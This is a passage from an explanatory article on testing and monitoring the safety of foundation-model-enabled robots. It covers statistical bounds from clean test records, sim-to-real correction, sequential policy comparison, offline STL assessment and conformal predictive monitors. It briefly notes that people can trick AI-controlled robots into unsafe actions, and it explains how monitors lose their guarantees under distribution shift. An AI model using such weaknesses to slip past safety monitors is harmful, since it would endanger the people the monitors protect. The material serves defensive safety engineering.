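Two position papers from 2026 recommend several layers of protection. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues that static verification and end-to-end training are both insufficient when tasks, surroundings and people's expectations keep changing. It proposes separate modules for monitoring and intervention that would check whether an action is physically safe, whether a decision suits the context, and whether the robot's behaviour matches what people want and expect. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for layered guardrails that take context into account, because people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions.

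Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If two detectors each miss one person in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000. But if bad lighting blinds both in one case out of 500, the combined miss rate is at least 1 in 500. A camera and a laser range-finder are therefore usually a better pair than two cameras.

### What a clean test record establishes

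Testing doesn't require a model of the robot. A test run includes any slipping, misread objects and map errors that occur, and every violation counts, regardless of its cause.

Let p be the unknown probability that a run violates the formula. The probability of no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

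(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A higher p would make a clean record even less likely. The limit on p is about 15% for Corsi and colleagues' 18 hardware runs without a collision, and about 1.5% for each set of 200 simulated runs by Yüksel and Aksaray. The rule of thumb 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

Getting the limit on the violation rate below 1% takes 299 runs without a violation, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. A single violation in 200 runs raises the limit from 1.5% to nearly 2.4%. Even a violation rate of 1.5% may be too high in practice, since a robot that carries out ten missions a day would break its constraint about once a week.

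The runs also have to be independent. Suppose testers run the robot 20 times in each of ten houses and see no violations. If violations depend mostly on the house, for example because some houses have slippery rugs, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 200. The upper limit on the share of houses with a problem is then about 26%.

### Getting more from fewer real runs

Most robot tests are much smaller. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of robot manipulation often use only 10 to 60 trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) calculates that even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. According to *RoboLab* (2026), ten runs measure a success rate near 50% only to within about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 runs to within about 10. The number of available robots and test environments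 limits how many real runs are possible, as *X2Real* (2026) notes. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tries to make better use of these runs by choosing the most informative test conditions, such as a particular camera angle or table height.

Simulated runs are cheap, but the results may be biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct this bias with a small number of real runs. Their method, SureSim, begins with a large random sample of test scenes, each with particular objects in particular positions. The policy attempts every scene in simulation. Testers then choose some of the scenes at random and repeat them with a real robot. The estimated real success rate is

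average simulated result over all scenes + average of (real result − simulated result) over the repeated scenes.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 72% of 1,000 simulated scenes. Testers then repeat 40 of these scenes with the real robot. The policy succeeded in 30 of the 40 in simulation but succeeds in 24 with the real robot, so the simulator overestimated the success rate on these scenes by 15 percentage points. Subtracting 15 points from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 57%.

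The estimate is more precise when simulation and reality agree on more of the individual scenes. If they disagree on only 6 of the 40, the standard error is about 6 points, compared with 8 for the 40 real runs alone. If they disagree on 18, with 12 successes only in simulation and 6 only in reality, the correction is still 15 points, but the standard error rises to about 10, so the testers would have gotten a more precise estimate from the real runs alone.

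SureSim computes a confidence interval that is valid for any number of runs, as long as the scenes are a random sample of the conditions the testers care about and the scores have known limits. It doesn't use standard errors, which can be unreliable in small samples. A poor simulator makes the interval wider but doesn't invalidate it, whereas an inaccurate dynamics model can invalidate a safety proof.

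Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a diffusion policy trained for a single task and a version of π0 fine-tuned on several tasks, varying the objects and starting conditions. With SureSim, they needed about 20–25% fewer real runs to get similarly tight bounds. They also describe a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for the simulator to help. The savings are useful but modest, and they apply to estimates of average performance. To help measure how often a rare violation occurs, a simulator would have to reproduce its causes, such as a wheel slipping on a rug.

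Sometimes testers only need to know whether a new policy is better than an old one. It is tempting to check the results after every run and stop as soon as the difference looks convincing, but with ordinary statistical tests this increases the risk of a false conclusion. Snyder and colleagues' method, N-SCORE, allows it. The evidence score starts at 1, and after each pair of runs a program multiplies it by

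1 + ξ · (new policy's result − old policy's result).

Results range from 0 to 1, and the program sets the weight ξ, also between 0 and 1, using only earlier runs. If the score reaches 20, the testers conclude that the new policy is better. If the new policy is no better, the multiplier is at most 1 on average, so the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each clear win multiplies the score by 1.5, so eight in a row would raise it past 20, to about 25.6.

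On data that included over 4,500 real runs, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed sample size. It often reached a conclusion sooner when policies received partial credit for unfinished tasks. A robustness value, rescaled to between 0 and 1, could likewise be used to score each run.

### ROVER: an assessment from outside

A regulator may have no access to the policy network, and its parameters would reveal little anyway. *ROVER* (Sakano, An et al., 2025) proposes an assessment that uses only recordings of the robot's behaviour. An outside assessor writes the requirements in STL, weights each one by importance, and computes the robustness value of every recorded run.

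For each requirement, the assessor reports the satisfaction rate, the average robustness value, the worst value, and the average among runs that violated the requirement. The assessor recommends improving the policy if violations are frequent or serious, and studying the rare cases if the worst violation is much more serious than the average one. A weighted sum of the robustness measures gives an overall safety score, which the designers can use when retraining the policy.

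Sakano and colleagues applied ROVER to a car in the video game Mario Kart and to TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach random targets without hitting obstacles. Both policies were trained with reinforcement learning, and neither was a foundation model. After the assessment, the designers changed the rewards, for example by penalising speeding more heavily, and retrained the policies. The TurtleBot3 figures in the table come from simulation.

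| Application | Requirement | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario Kart | Stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Mario Kart | After leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Mario Kart | In a sharp turn, don't accelerate until the car has almost stopped turning | 87% | 95% |
| TurtleBot3 | After a sharp turn, start a gentle stretch within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
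| TurtleBot3 | Reach the target within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| TurtleBot3 | Move away from a nearby obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The average improvement is 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report 43.8, apparently because they misprinted the rise from 9% to 36% as 53 points. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the assessment. They deliberately under-trained the first TurtleBot3 policy and gave the second a few hundred more training episodes, which might have improved it even with the old rewards.

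The Mario Kart results show why an assessor needs several measures. Before retraining, 70% of the runs broke the speed limit, by about 11 km/h on average. The average robustness value for the limit was still close to zero, at −0.13, because the other runs stayed about 26 km/h below the limit and almost cancelled out the violations. After retraining, only one run in 100 violated the rule about returning to the track, but that violation was as severe as the worst one before retraining. With one violation in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as 4.7%.

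The weights need care because robustness values have different scales. After retraining, the average TurtleBot3 violation was 0.01 for the turning rule and 0.31 for the deadline to reach the target. With equal weights, the deadline would count about 30 times as much as the turning rule in this part of the score, regardless of how important the assessor considered each one.

Sakano and colleagues also ran both policies on a real TurtleBot3, in a smaller area and at half speed. The retrained policy followed a smoother path than the original but turned more often than it had in simulation. They report a 27% improvement in smooth driving on the real robot but give no satisfaction rates for those runs. The figure matches the 27-percentage-point rise in simulation, from 9% to 36%.

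### Predicting violations during a run

ROVER scores a run only after it has finished. A predictive monitor estimates during the run whether the robot will satisfy the formula, ideally early enough for a backup policy to take over.

*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model on recorded runs to generate possible continuations from the current state. Its monitor, GenQPM, computes the robustness value of each continuation and finds a range that contains most of these values. It then adjusts the range by conformal prediction, using recorded runs that the model did not train on.

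For example, the generated continuations might give a robustness range of 0.10 to 0.60 metres. If the calibration runs show that the monitor must extend its ranges by 0.15 metres at each end to achieve 90% coverage, the range becomes −0.05 to 0.75 metres. Because this includes negative values, a cautious robot would switch to its backup policy.

A single range is less useful when the robot could do several very different things. Suppose a car at a crossroads can turn left, turn right or go straight, and only going straight would break a rule. A range covering all three options extends from clear violation to clear satisfaction. GenQPM therefore sorts the continuations by manoeuvre and calibrates a separate range for each. In tests on navigation and driving, these ranges were much narrower than a single range for all manoeuvres. Separate calibration also prevents good coverage of common manoeuvres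 from hiding poor coverage of rare, dangerous ones.

As with translated instructions, the coverage guarantee no longer holds if new runs differ systematically from the calibration runs, for instance because of a new rug or an update to the foundation model. The true values might then often lie 0.4 metres outside the uncorrected ranges, but the monitor would still extend those ranges by only 0.15 metres. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only one prediction at a time, so a monitor that makes 60 predictions during a run may well be wrong at least once.

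An operator can look for such changes by comparing predictions with results. With one prediction per run and 90% coverage, about ten predictions in 100 should miss. If 25 miss, conditions have almost certainly changed, but by then the robot has relied on 25 wrong predictions.

### Combining limits across stages

An error at one stage can cause a failure much later. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) note that when a robot misidentifies an object early in a task, the mistake can have no visible effect until the robot makes contact with something. They also warn that making one stage safer doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

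If each stage has an error limit, a simple rule called the union bound combines them. Suppose the translation is wrong in at most 5% of missions, perception in at most 3%, and control fails in at most 1%. The probability that at least one stage fails is at most

5% + 3% + 1% = 9%,

so all three succeed in at least 91% of missions. This holds even if the errors are related, for example because unusual instructions tend to involve unusual objects. If the errors were independent, the result would be 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 91.2%, so assuming independence would gain very little.

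Each limit must cover a whole mission. If perception has a 3% error limit per image and the robot relies on 60 images, the limits add up to 180%, so they guarantee nothing. The limits must also apply to the same kinds of mission, since a perception test on chairs and tables gives little evidence of how well perception will work on a mission to find a TV remote.

When the limits come from tests, their uncertainties also add up. If three limits each hold with 95% confidence, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. To reach 95% overall, each limit needs about 98.3% confidence. For the 3% perception limit, this raises the required number of error-free test missions from 99 to 135.

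There is most room for improvement where the error limit is largest. A perfect controller would raise the combined figure from 91% to 92%, while halving the translation errors would raise it to 93.5%.
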